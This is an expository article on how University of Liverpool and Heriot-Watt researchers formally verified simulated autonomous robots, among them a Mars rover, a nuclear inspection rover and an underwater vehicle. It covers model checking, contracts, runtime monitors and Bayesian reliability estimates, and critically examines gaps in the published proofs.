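# Formal verification and certification of autonomous robots in the ORCA Hub

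## The research group, its methods, and a first example on a simulated Mars rover

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement. It is of particular interest for autonomous systems, which decide and act without a human operator to correct a bad choice. Around 2018, a group of computer scientists at the University of Liverpool began applying it to robots meant for places that people cannot easily or safely reach, such as offshore installations, nuclear waste stores and the surface of Mars. Part of their funding came from the ORCA Hub (Offshore Robotics for Certification of Assets), a UK research programme.

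The hub's name literally refers to robots that help certify offshore equipment. The Liverpool group worked on the prior question of how to show that the robot itself will behave as required. The answer matters for certification, in which an independent body determines that a system complies with regulations.

### The hubs and the team

ORCA was one of several UK hubs for robotics and AI in hazardous environments, funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. The Liverpool researchers also drew on two others, Robotics and AI for Nuclear (RAIN) and Future AI and Robotics for Space (FAIR-SPACE), which *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) names in full in its acknowledgements. The grant numbers, which can be used to trace which hub paid for which robot, are EP/R026173 for ORCA, EP/R026084 for RAIN and EP/R026092 for FAIR-SPACE.

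The Mars rover study described below acknowledges funding from the RAIN and FAIR-SPACE hubs, not ORCA. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), which covers an inspection rover in a simulated nuclear waste store, credits all three hubs and another UK grant, the TAS Verifiability Node (EP/V026801). Only *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018), a study of an underwater vehicle, names ORCA as its sole funder. Researchers at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh wrote it with Michael Fisher and Matt Webster of Liverpool. "ORCA Hub work" is therefore a loose label, because the same people applied the same methods to different hubs' robots.

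The six people who wrote the nuclear rover paper all worked at Liverpool when they began it in 2018. By the August 2026 revision, Matt Luckcuck was at Nottingham, Marie Farrell, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher were at Manchester, Rafael Cardoso was at Aberdeen, and Angelo Ferrando was at Modena and Reggio Emilia in Italy.

### What the group found in the literature

One of the first products of the hub funding was *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a literature survey by Luckcuck, Farrell, Dennis, Fisher and Clare Dixon (2018), which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in 2019. In May 2018, they searched Google Scholar for papers published since 2007, examined 156 and judged 63 to be in scope. They looked at only the first five pages of results, so the counts describe a sample of the field.

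*A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), a short companion paper by the same five authors, gives the main figures. The most common way to describe a robot was a state-transition system (33 cases), which lists the situations a program can be in and the steps between them. The most common way to write down a requirement was a logic (32 cases), typically a temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". Model checking combines the two by searching all of a system's possible states to see whether a stated property always holds, and model checkers were the most frequently used tools. Theorem provers, which construct a mathematical proof, were much rarer. Luckcuck and colleagues attribute this to the expertise needed to use them.

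Tests and simulations exercise only part of what a program can do, and field tests can endanger people and hardware. The survey does not dismiss them, though, and cites an experiment by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which even a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field test. Formal models have their own weakness, which roboticists call the reality gap: a model may never be close enough to the real world for its results to carry over. Luckcuck and colleagues add a second gap, the "last link" between a formal model and the code meant to implement it; a proof about the model is of little use if the code behaves differently.

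The survey concluded that no single formalism can adequately check every aspect of a robot. This conclusion leads to heterogeneous verification, which uses a different method, formal or not, for each part of a system. The Mars rover was a worked example.

### The simulated mission

NASA's Curiosity rover has limited autonomy, and its ground team makes most of the decisions. This is slow because a message takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) asked what assurance one could offer if software on the rover made the decisions instead.

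The researchers worked entirely in simulation. They started with a teaching website's model of Curiosity, built from public NASA data and 3D models. The model runs in the Gazebo simulator and uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for building robot software from communicating parts called nodes. The simulated rover has six wheels, a retractable arm and a mast with a camera, but lacks some of the real vehicle's sensors.

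On its patrol mission, the rover starts at an origin point, waits until its wheels, arm and mast report that they are ready, and then drives round three waypoints, A, B and C, in that order. If radiation at a waypoint is high, the rover should skip that waypoint until the level has fallen. If the wind is strong, it should not open the arm or the mast, although it needs both open to collect data. The researchers assumed that the rover has a map in advance and never runs short of battery power.

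The original model took its commands from a human operator. Cardoso and colleagues replaced the operator with an agent, the software component that makes a robot's high-level decisions. The agent has four actions: drive in a direction, drive to a waypoint, open or close the arm, and open or close the mast. They also rewrote the control software for the wheels, arm and mast as pairs of client and server nodes, so that the agent can receive feedback on a task in progress or cancel it.

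### How the agent chooses a plan

The agent is a BDI (belief-desire-intention) program, written in terms of what the agent believes, wants and has chosen to do. These psychological terms name data structures in the program. A belief, for example, is an entry in the program's store of information, and it may be incomplete or wrong. The program is written in Gwendolen, a language whose designers intended its programs to be verifiable.

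A Gwendolen programmer supplies a set of plans in advance. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out the form of a plan:

`trigger : guard ← body`

The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new goal or a new belief. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs that must hold before the plan can be used. The body is a list of steps, which may add or delete beliefs, set new goals, or call an action that other software carries out. When an event occurs, the agent looks for a plan with a matching trigger and a guard that its current beliefs satisfy. The selected plan then becomes an intention, which Stringer and colleagues describe as the sequence of steps to be performed.

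In an example from the 2013 paper, a robot searches a grid of squares for a survivor after an earthquake. Its goal is to reach a state in which it can leave. One plan for that goal applies if the robot believes it is at a certain square, has no belief that a human is there, and believes another square is still unchecked. The plan's body records the current square as empty, updates the robot's believed position to the new square, and sends the motors a command to move there. A different plan applies if the robot believes a human is in its square.

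### How AJPF explores the agent's runs

A model checker can examine the agent's decisions because they sit in one program made of explicit rules. The group used AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which checks the agent program itself rather than a separate model of it, so the "last link" problem largely disappears for this component. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) add in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that the checking takes place before the mission, so it does not slow the agent down in operation.

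A Gwendolen program runs inside an interpreter written in Java. AJPF runs that interpreter on a special version of the Java virtual machine, the software that executes Java programs. Wherever execution could continue in more than one way, this machine records that point, follows one branch, then returns to follow the next, until it has covered them all.

Some of the most important branches come from the sensors. The person doing the verification works out which perceptions could reach the agent, and the model checker then tries every combination of them. In the earthquake example, each time the robot requests sensor input, it either sees a human or does not. AJPF explores both cases, so the check does not require assumptions about where survivors are likely to be.

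Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that checking a program in this way is typically much slower than checking a model of it. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016), which proposes a different agent architecture, describes AJPF's execution of all possible paths as a significant bottleneck. The number of distinct states must also be finite, and AJPF cannot check a general statement about "any waypoint", so the person doing the verification has to write a separate property for each one.

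### One property, symbol by symbol

Cardoso and colleagues wrote out three such properties for the rover, one per waypoint. The first is:

`□(A_rover move_to_waypoint(A) → ◇B_rover at(A))`

| Part of the formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| `□` | At every moment of the run, it is true that |
| `A_rover move_to_waypoint(A)` | if the latest action to change the environment was the rover agent's command to move to waypoint A |
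| `→` | then |
| `◇` | now or at some later moment |
| `B_rover at(A)` | the rover agent believes that it is at waypoint A |

The A at the front of the formula is the operator for actions, and the A in brackets is the name of a place. AJPF checks the formula against every run of the program, so a positive result means that, in every run, each command to move to A is eventually followed by the belief "at A". The formula sets no deadline, so a belief that arrives an hour after the command still satisfies it.

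The formula also does not specify where the rover actually is. If the wheels slip in sand and the rover stops several metres short of A, but the navigation software reports that it has arrived, the agent believes it is at A and the property holds. The earthquake robot is an even clearer example, because its plan adds the belief about the new square before it orders the motors to move. AJPF can therefore prove that the robot will believe it has reached a square even if its motors are broken.

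Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a robot together with the real world, and that users cannot find the assumptions buried in models that attempt it. They also found that hybrid automata, the traditional way to model software and physical processes together, cope poorly with complicated decisions. They therefore set out to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. A human operator can likewise be expected to decide well on the information available, but not to vouch for the instruments. Any resulting guarantee is, in their words, about "the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects".

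One can get from belief back to the world, but only by adding assumptions. For the earthquake robot, AJPF established on a grid of three by three squares that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then stated three further conditions:

- the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square;
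- the robot believes it is at a square exactly when it is there;
- the human does not move.

From these and the AJPF result, an automatic prover derived that the robot will actually find the human. Without the third condition, the proof fails because the robot and human might keep missing each other.

The Curiosity study contains no corresponding step. Concluding that the rover reaches A would require adding the second of these conditions, correct movement, and finding evidence for it. Cardoso and colleagues do not state that condition. They also do not describe which perceptions they supplied to the agent during the check, which matters because a belief about arrival must come from either a sensor report or the program's own bookkeeping.

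### Sensor input and messages

AJPF handles only agent programs, so the team needed other tools for the rest of the rover. They used Dafny for the interface between the agent and its surroundings. In Dafny, a programmer writes conditions next to the code, and an automated theorem prover tries to prove that the code always meets them. One condition requires the list of actions to be empty if any of the wheels, arm or mast is not ready. Another requires the environment to count as "Fine" whenever wind speed and radiation are both below 5. A third requires that, on every pass through the main loop, the rover is not at waypoint B while radiation there is too high. To make this last check meaningful, the team included a simple model of how the radiation at B decays over time.

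The Dafny program is a model, separate from the software that runs in the simulation. It includes its own version of the rover's decision-making, and there is no proof that this version always makes the same choices as the Gwendolen agent.

The team next examined the messages that carry the agent's decisions to the rover's wheels. Working from the rover's ROS code, they described the client and server nodes in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for sequences of events. They then used the model checker FDR4 to check three requirements. When a client sends a task, the correct server must begin it. The client must eventually get a result back. When the agent gives an instruction, the server must report that it is ready and the agent must eventually receive the result.

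### What runtime monitors add

All of these checks take place before the mission and depend on assumptions about what the rover will encounter. Runtime verification, in which software checks a running system's behaviour against a formal specification, can test some of those assumptions during the mission. The group's tool for this, ROSMonitoring, places a monitor between chosen nodes. Messages between the nodes must pass through the monitor, which compares each one with the specification.

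The team took the specification for the rover's monitor from the Dafny model. The monitor checks that wind speed and radiation are always positive numbers, and that the environment is reported as "Fine" when both are below 5. It detects when the running system departs from the assumptions of the Dafny proof. Monitoring also let the team check code that the other tools could not. The rover's nodes are written in C++ or Python, and the team considered it infeasible at the time to formally verify that code directly.

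A monitor gives weaker assurance than a model checker because it examines only the current run, but it is fast and can stay on the robot after deployment. It can only compare messages with a rule, so it would accept a plausible low reading from a faulty wind sensor. For the same reason, it cannot by itself confirm that the rover's believed position matches its actual position. The monitor that Cardoso and colleagues present checks wind and radiation, not location, so the assumption behind the "at A" property remains unchecked. Checking that assumption would require a second source of information about the rover's location.

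### Four results without a formal link

The study produced evidence about four parts of one robot. A statement about the whole mission, such as that the rover never drives into dangerous radiation, depends on several of these parts, because the readings must be right, the agent must choose correctly, and the commands must arrive. Cardoso and colleagues did not derive any such statement. They used the formal models only as a guide to what the monitors should check, and left linking the results in a common framework to future work. The group's later nuclear rover study addresses this with contracts, which state the assumptions about each node's inputs and the guarantees about its outputs.

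The paper also doesn't report running times, the sizes of the searches, or any errors the tools uncovered. It is good evidence that one team can apply four quite different tools to the same ROS robot, but it gives much less evidence about how much effort that takes or whether the tools would catch faults that ordinary testing misses.

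## An inspection rover in a simulated nuclear waste store

In their later paper on a nuclear inspection rover, Luckcuck and colleagues use contracts to provide the formal link that the Curiosity study lacked. If one node's guarantee satisfies the next node's assumption, engineers can check each node separately, using whatever method suits it, and still draw a conclusion about the two together.

### The mission

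The rover is a Jackal, a small commercial ground vehicle, in a Gazebo model of a nuclear waste store. The team added a Gwendolen agent to an existing simulation to make the high-level decisions. Starting from the door (waypoint 0), the rover should visit 12 numbered waypoints and measure the radiation at each. A reading below 120 is green, a reading from 120 up to 250 is orange, and a reading of 250 or more is red. The paper gives no units. As in the Curiosity study, the battery never runs out.

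The mission has four requirements:

- The rover should inspect each waypoint as long as the radiation there is not high ("red").
- It needs to inspect each waypoint only once.
- If the radiation at a waypoint is too high, it should abandon the mission and return to the entrance.
- Eventually, either it has inspected every waypoint or the mission has ended in failure because of high radiation.

### Five steps and four nodes

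The method has five steps, the last two of which can run in parallel:

1. Reduce the ROS program to a manageable model.
2. Write a contract for each node in the model.
3. Combine the contracts to derive properties of the whole system.
4. Verify each node against its contract.
5. Generate runtime monitors from the contracts.

ROS can draw a graph of a program's nodes automatically, but the graph is often too large to reason about. The team therefore leaves out or merges nodes, especially those from well-tested libraries. For the Jackal, they merged the speed controller and the standard path-planning package into one Navigation node. The agent runs outside ROS, so they added it to the model by hand. The resulting model has four nodes.

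| Node | Assumes | Guarantees | Method of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Nothing | It outputs exactly one estimated position | Code review |
| Navigation | There is exactly one estimated position | It reports arrival at a point exactly when the agent has ordered a move there and the estimated position matches | 47 simulated runs |
| Agent | The radiation status is green, orange or red | It inspects a waypoint not yet inspected, moves on if the radiation is safe, and otherwise, or after the last waypoint, returns to the door | AJPF |
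| Radiation Sensor | The reading is zero or more | When told to inspect a waypoint, it records the waypoint as inspected and classifies the reading | Proof by hand |

The team wrote the contracts in their own language, RCL (ROS Contract Language). It is a plain-text form of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". An RCL contract also lists the ROS topics (named channels on which nodes publish messages) that correspond to the node's inputs and outputs.

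### How contracts combine

A contract with assumption A and guarantee G has the meaning `A ⇒ ◇G`: if the input satisfies A, the node will eventually produce an output that satisfies G. There is no deadline. When node 1 feeds node 2, the rule for chaining them is:

- `A₁ ⇒ ◇G₁` (node 1 meets its contract)
- `A₂ ⇒ ◇G₂` (node 2 meets its contract)
- `G₁ ⇒ A₂` (node 1's guarantee satisfies node 2's assumption)
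- therefore `A₁ ⇒ ◇G₂`

The same pattern extends to a chain of any length. Other rules cover a node that feeds several others, a node that takes input from several others, and loops. The rule for several inputs relies on the simplifying assumption that outputs persist, so that all the inputs are available together. Whoever applies the rule must ensure this is true of the robot.

Luckcuck and colleagues work through one derivation for the rover. The Agent takes input from Navigation and the Radiation Sensor, so they use the rule for several inputs. They must show that the two nodes' guarantees together imply the Agent's assumption that the radiation status is green, orange or red. This assumption holds because the contracts define the status as a variable that can take only those three values. They conclude that if the rover has a single estimated position and the radiation reading is zero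 or more, the Agent's guarantee will eventually hold.

The result is modest because the crucial implication follows from the definition of the variable alone, and would hold whatever Navigation guaranteed. The team argues in prose that the Agent's guarantees support all four mission requirements, but does not derive the fourth, that the mission always ends in full inspection or a radiation failure. A derivation would have to follow the loop from the Agent to Navigation and back for each waypoint. Proofs about loops usually need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and the team leaves a general way of defining invariants to future work.

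### Evidence for the three supporting nodes

The conclusion also depends on each node meeting its contract. For Localisation, the team read the code and found that its message format can hold only one position at a time. They decided against an experiment because the simulated sensors have no noise, so the position estimate for a stationary rover could never change. The contract doesn't require the single position to be correct, so a node that always placed the rover at the door would satisfy it.

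To test Navigation, the team wrote an agent that picked a random accessible point in the store, drove the rover there and stopped. They then compared the goal with the rover's true position in the simulator. The Curiosity study lacked this kind of evidence that a rover reporting arrival had reached the right place. Over 47 runs, the rover stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal, with distances ranging from 8 to 43 cm. The team had set the path planner's tolerance to 25 cm and concluded that the node meets its contract.

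The figures do not support that conclusion. A contract covers every run, so an average within the tolerance does not satisfy it. Even if the 25 cm applies separately to each of the two map directions, the largest permitted miss is about 35 cm, and one run stopped 43 cm away. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 4 mm and infers that the rover nearly always stops about 21 cm away. That standard deviation is impossible because, with a mean of 21.4 cm and runs at 8 cm and 43 cm, the figure for all 47 runs must be at least 3.7 cm, even if the other 45 were identical. Perhaps the team meant 4 cm, in which case several runs may have exceeded 25 cm, but the paper does not give the number.

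The team modelled the Radiation Sensor node as a few lines of code and verified the model with a short proof in Hoare logic, which derives what must be true after a program runs from what was true before. One of the four statements they proved is that if the radiation at a waypoint is below 120 beforehand, the output is green afterwards. The full proofs in the appendix use thresholds of 10 and 20 instead of 120 and 250, but the same reasoning works for both pairs. The proofs apply only to the model, not to the node's actual code.

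### An inspection property that allowed a missed waypoint

The team put most of its formal effort into the Agent. When the navigation software reports that a move has succeeded, the agent program performs the action `inspect`, records the waypoint as inspected and adopts the goal of inspecting the next one. If the agent comes to believe that the radiation is orange or red, it heads for the door.

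AJPF works with the agent's beliefs and actions and handles coordinates badly, so the team had to translate the contract. "The rover is at waypoint 4" became "the agent believes it was going to waypoint 4 and that the move has succeeded". They also wrote a separate property for each waypoint. For waypoint 4, the guarantee that the rover inspects where it stops became, in shortened form:

`□((B going(4) ∧ B move_succeeded ∧ no_danger) → ◇D inspect)`

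Here `B` marks a belief and `D` marks the agent's latest action. `no_danger` means that the agent does not believe the radiation is orange, does not believe it is red, and is not already returning to the door.

The property is weak because the `inspect` action carries no waypoint number. If the program skips the inspection at waypoint 4 but inspects waypoint 5, the property still holds for waypoint 4, because an `inspect` action took place at some time after the rover arrived there. Luckcuck and colleagues noticed this and checked a second version, which requires the agent to eventually believe that it has inspected the waypoint in question. The program adds that belief separately for each waypoint, so inspecting waypoint 5 no longer satisfies the property for waypoint 4. The paper prints the second formula without a waypoint number, apparently by mistake, since the surrounding text describes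 the belief correctly.

The repaired property again depends on what the Agent believes, which may differ from what happened. The program adds the belief immediately after the `inspect` action rather than taking it from the sensor, although the contract lists the sensor's confirmation as one of the Agent's inputs. The repaired property would therefore still hold if the sensor failed to take a reading at waypoint 4.

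### Mismatches that the checks did not catch

AJPF checks the program against properties that people have written. It cannot check whether those properties match the mission requirements, and for this rover they do not fully match. The first requirement allows the rover to skip only red waypoints, but the contract and the program also send it back to the door after an orange reading. A reading of 130 at waypoint 3 would therefore end the mission with nine waypoints unvisited, all of which might be green. A site operator might well prefer the more cautious rover, but the requirement would then need to be rewritten.

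The fourth requirement also has a gap. If the navigation software reports that a move has failed, the agent prints "Failure" and does nothing more, so the rover has neither inspected everything nor stopped because of radiation.

The formula for the Agent's third guarantee also contains a mistake. In English, the guarantee is that the rover returns to the door if the radiation is dangerous or no waypoints remain. The formula requires a return whenever there is some number i for which waypoint i + 1 does not exist. Since there is no waypoint 13, the number 12 always meets this condition, so a rover that obeyed the formula would always have to head for the door. The AJPF check did not reveal the mistake because the team translated the guarantee by hand and used the condition they intended, arrival at waypoint 12.

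Luckcuck and colleagues deliberately leave the link between contracts and node checks informal so that engineers can use any method, including testing. They present a second agent, written in Dafny, to show that one implementation can replace another under the same contract. Dafny proved all the conditions they attached to this agent. But the contract requires a move to the next waypoint, and the corresponding Dafny condition requires only a move to some waypoint, so the proof doesn't establish that the replacement meets the contract.

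### Turning guarantees into monitors

The runtime monitors are meant to catch errors in the earlier steps. The team's tool Vanda extracts a node's name, topics and guarantees from its RCL contract and writes two files. The first specifies which topics ROSMonitoring should watch. The second contains the guarantees, written in RML (Runtime Monitoring Language), and a separate program called an oracle checks each message against them.

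Vanda translates a guarantee piece by piece, rewriting "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q". For example, one guarantee is that a rover at an uninspected waypoint i receives the command to inspect i. The monitor checks for every message that the rover is not at waypoint i, or has already inspected i, or the command is to inspect i. The translation of the Agent's first guarantee, as printed in the paper, is less faithful. It omits the condition that the rover has inspected the current waypoint and replaces that waypoint's number with a wildcard, so the destination does not have to be the next waypoint.

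Vanda ignores the assumptions in a contract. The team reasons that a node's assumptions usually follow from the guarantees of the nodes that feed it, so monitoring both would be redundant. Other assumptions are trivially true or concern the environment. Because Vanda ignores assumptions, an alarm cannot show whether a node failed or received input outside its assumptions.

The monitor would miss some faults. The Radiation Sensor assumes a reading of zero or more, and its guarantee covers only such readings. If broken hardware reported −5, the team's model of the node would classify it as green and the monitor would find no violation. By contrast, the Curiosity rover's monitor checked that radiation readings were positive.

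The team measured the monitors' overhead by timing the mission with and without them. Averaged over 30 runs, the difference was negligible. The monitors only recorded violations and did not block any messages, and Luckcuck and colleagues note that earlier tests of ROSMonitoring found almost no overhead under that condition. According to the paper's text, the rover visited all the waypoints in this experiment, but according to the graph's caption, it turned back at waypoint 7 because of dangerous radiation.

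### Later versions of ROSMonitoring

Vanda uses the first version of ROSMonitoring, which can monitor only topics. ROS nodes also communicate through services, in which one node sends a request and waits for a reply, and through actions, which are long-running tasks such as driving to a point. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) added support for services. The monitor is placed between the two nodes and checks both the request and the reply.

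They also addressed the problem that messages on different topics can reach a monitor out of order. They tested this on the battery system of a firefighting drone, in which a supervisor node reads the battery level, reports a status and changes the colour of a warning light. Over ten runs, a monitor that processed messages in order of arrival often reported violations that had not occurred, because a status report arrived before the battery reading it was based on. Once the monitor sorted messages by publication time, every verdict was correct.

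Sorting causes delay, however. The monitor holds messages until it has at least one from every channel. Requests to change the light are rare, so other messages piled up until the battery had fallen to 40%. The system can also lock up if the monitor is holding the message that would trigger the one it is waiting for. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues therefore recommend sorting for safety-critical systems only where timing is not critical. The nuclear rover avoids the problem because all its contracts refer to a single topic.

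*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) added support for actions in November 2026. It lets a monitor follow a task from the first request to the final result and intervene if the task breaks a rule. If the monitor deleted a forbidden request, the node that sent it would wait indefinitely for an answer, so the monitor has to send back a valid refusal. Once a task is under way, blocking its progress reports does not stop the robot, so the monitor has to send a cancellation request.

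In a simulation of a wheeled robot with an arm, a monitor allowed driving only while the arm was in a safe position and blocked new arm movements during driving. This required no changes to the driving or arm software. In separate stress tests, the added time grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. Vanda cannot yet generate monitors for services or actions.

### How widely the method applies

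Luckcuck and colleagues reviewed 56 published verifications from their earlier literature survey to assess whether the contract method would suit each system. They judged that it would suit 20, three of which involved ROS nodes. Another 20 concerned swarms or other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules cannot describe. Four systems had no separate modules to write contracts for. Nine systems, mostly fixed teams of robots, were borderline, as was a paper about a failed verification. These categories account for at most 54 of the 56 papers. The team based these judgements on their own reading and did not apply the method to the 20 systems.

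The new rules were tried on one rover built without ROS, which an earlier project had modelled in the engineering tool Simulink. That project had verified that the rover never runs out of battery, but applying the new rules to the contracts of its parts showed only that it recharges fully when required. The results differ because the earlier method started from a stated requirement and tested whether the contracts implied it, whereas the new rules start from the contracts and derive what follows, which may not be the property the operator needs.

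### Work still done by hand

Only one of the five steps, generating the monitors, is automatic, and for that the team first had to make the agent publish some of its internal beliefs to a topic. People simplify the node graph, write the contracts, apply the combination rules and translate each contract for the chosen verification tool. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by contrast, the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

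Some of the rover's problems arose earlier, when English requirements were translated into formulas. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) turns a requirement written in restricted English, such as "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0", into a temporal-logic formula and a diagram of its meaning. In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) describe using it on four systems, including the Simulink rover, for which they wrote 28 requirements. FRET's language has no "for all", so they needed workarounds to express statements about every member of a group. They still translated requirements by hand for several of the verification tools.

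Another of the four systems was a robotic arm for grasping spent rocket stages in orbit. Farrell and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for it and built ROSMonitoring monitors from them by hand. They ran the monitors in simulation and on a physical test bed, so this case includes hardware evidence, which the nuclear rover case lacks. The monitors revealed errors in the requirements, which the team corrected.

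## An underwater vehicle and a wind-farm drone

AJPF checks whether an agent program can ever break a rule, but not how often a mission will go wrong. Currents, muddy water and changing wind could make almost any offshore mission fail, so two ORCA-funded studies, both led from Heriot-Watt, examined how likely failure is.

### Markov chains and queries

Both studies use probabilistic model checking, which computes the likelihood of an outcome from a model of the system. The model here is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and moves between them in steps, beginning from a starting state. At each step, the probabilities of moving to each other state or staying put add up to 1. They depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

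Suppose that at every step a searching vehicle has a 5% chance of finding its target, a 1% chance of breaking down and a 94% chance of having to keep searching. Let f be the probability that it eventually breaks down. Either it breaks down at once, or it is still searching and faces the same odds again, so f = 0.01 + 0.94f, which gives f = 1/6. A realistic model has one such equation for every state. Both studies used PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, to solve them. The query "what is the probability of reaching the failure state?" looks like this:

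`P=? [ F failed ]`

`F` means "eventually". PRISM can also check whether the probability stays below a stated limit or compute an average, such as the expected length of a mission.

### An underwater vehicle that turns valves

In the underwater study, Zhao and colleagues modelled a vehicle that searches for a valve panel and then turns the valves. They arranged the vehicle's states in three layers. The top layer contains normal operation, such as searching for the panel, the middle contains unsafe states, such as low visibility in muddy water, and the bottom contains failures, some catastrophic. From an unsafe state, the vehicle can either recover or fail.

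The example has only six states. For a real vehicle, engineers would take the top layer from the software that plans its actions and the other two from standard hazard analyses, such as fault trees. If the analysts overlook a hazard, every probability PRISM computes will omit it, which Zhao and colleagues list as a potential weakness.

Before launch, engineers estimate the unknown probabilities from earlier missions, laboratory simulations and expert opinion, then compute the vehicle's chances of success and of catastrophic failure. During the mission, on-board software updates the estimates with each new observation and recomputes both chances. If either crosses its limit, the vehicle could abort or restart the mission, although the study does not implement those responses. The checking software is separate from the planner, so it adds a second layer of protection against poor planning decisions.

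Running PRISM repeatedly on a small vehicle would take too much time and power. The researchers therefore run it once before launch, with letters in place of the unknown probabilities. This produces a formula, and the on-board computer only has to substitute the latest numbers into it.

### Estimating a failure that nobody has seen

The probability of a catastrophic failure from an unsafe state is the hardest number to supply. It may be as low as one in a billion, far too low to measure by testing. If such a failure occurred, engineers would probably redesign the vehicle, and the old data would no longer apply. So in practice they have only failure-free data, and ordinary estimates based on it are too optimistic.

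Zhao and colleagues used conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs before the data arrive, and updates it with observations. The analyst usually has to specify the whole prior, but in the conservative version they specify only the part they can justify, and the calculation uses the worst prior compatible with that part.

In the underwater study, the analyst states a confidence q that catastrophic failure from the unsafe state is impossible. The remaining 1 − q could sit anywhere. If it sat on a high failure probability, a long record without failures would have made that value implausible. If it sat on a tiny one, it would hardly matter. The worst case lies in between, at roughly 1 in n + 1, where n is the number of failure-free exits from the unsafe state. (A step that leaves the vehicle in the same state also counts as an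 exit.) The estimated failure probability is then at most:

`(1 − q) / (q(n + 1)) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ`

For q = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the first factor is 0.1 / (0.9 × 1,001), or about 0.000111. The second is about 0.368, so the product is about 4.1 in 100,000.

The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of failure-free exits, but it is also very sensitive to q. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bound by a factor of 11, as much as collecting 11 times as many failure-free exits would. The choice of q therefore needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that evidence of development to a strict safety standard could support beliefs of this kind, but they assume the value of 0.9 in their experiment.

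The method is also less cautious than its name implies. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that its conservatism is relative, because the worst prior depends on the claim, the data and the statistical model. The formula above also treats every exit as an independent trial, but ten steps through the same patch of muddy water are unlikely to be independent. Salako and Muhammad report earlier findings that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal. In an extreme case described in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), where runs may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a longer record of successes can reduce an assessor's conservative confidence that the failure probability is low.

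### When the data contradict the prior

More data are available for everyday events, such as finding the panel or losing visibility. The usual Bayesian estimate is a weighted average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency:

`(m × p + k) / (m + n)`

Here p is the prior estimate, m is its weight in imaginary observations, and k is the number of times the event occurred in n real observations.

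This average can hide a serious disagreement between the prior belief and the data, which statisticians call prior-data conflict. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) gives an example in which an engineer expects 75% of components to work and gives that belief the weight of eight observations. If 12 out of 16 components work, the estimate stays at 75%. If none work, it falls to 25%, but the spread around the estimate is the same in both cases.

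The remedy is to give ranges for both p and m and calculate the lowest and highest estimates they produce. Suppose the engineer expects 70% to 80% of components to work and gives that expectation the weight of one to eight observations. If 12 of 16 components work, the range narrows to 73–77%. If none work, it widens to 4–27%, because it is unclear how far the data should override the prior.

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to seven of the vehicle's transition probabilities. For one of its two search speeds, the prior range for the probability of finding the panel at any step was 0.01 to 0.1, and this prior carried the weight of 100 to 300 observations. The simulated vehicle found the panel on 85 of 1,566 steps, which narrowed the range to between 0.047 and 0.062. The true value in the simulation was 0.05.

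They propose using conflict as an alarm. If the water is muddier than on any earlier mission, for instance, the relevant ranges should widen and stay wide. The alarm could also expose a mistaken belief about the vehicle's state, which the Curiosity rover's monitor could not do. If a sensor misses the muddy water, the vehicle keeps searching as if visibility were normal. It neither finds the panel nor detects poor visibility, so several of its observed frequencies drift from their priors at once. The researchers describe this case but do not simulate it.

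However, a large amount of data can narrow a range even when it contradicts the prior, so a widening range is not a fully reliable signal. The range for one probability in the study narrowed this way, from 0.001–0.01 to 0.0097–0.012. Its upper end could rise above 0.01 only if the observed frequency was also above 0.01. An alarm would work better if it compared the observed frequency directly with the prior range.

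### Results from fifty simulated missions

Zhao and colleagues' experiments are simulations, although their abstract mentions "data from a real-world deployment" of underwater vehicles. The researchers chose the true probabilities themselves, drawing on PANDORA, a European project on underwater vehicles that can keep working under great uncertainty. They then used PRISM to generate 49 past missions and one current mission.

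Data from the first 49 missions gave the next one a probability of success between 0.857 and 0.961 and a probability of catastrophic failure between 0.0008 and 0.00155. During the fiftieth mission, these ranges widened for about 100 steps, partly because the vehicle had not yet found the panel. They narrowed when it found the panel at step 101 and generally kept narrowing as more data arrived.

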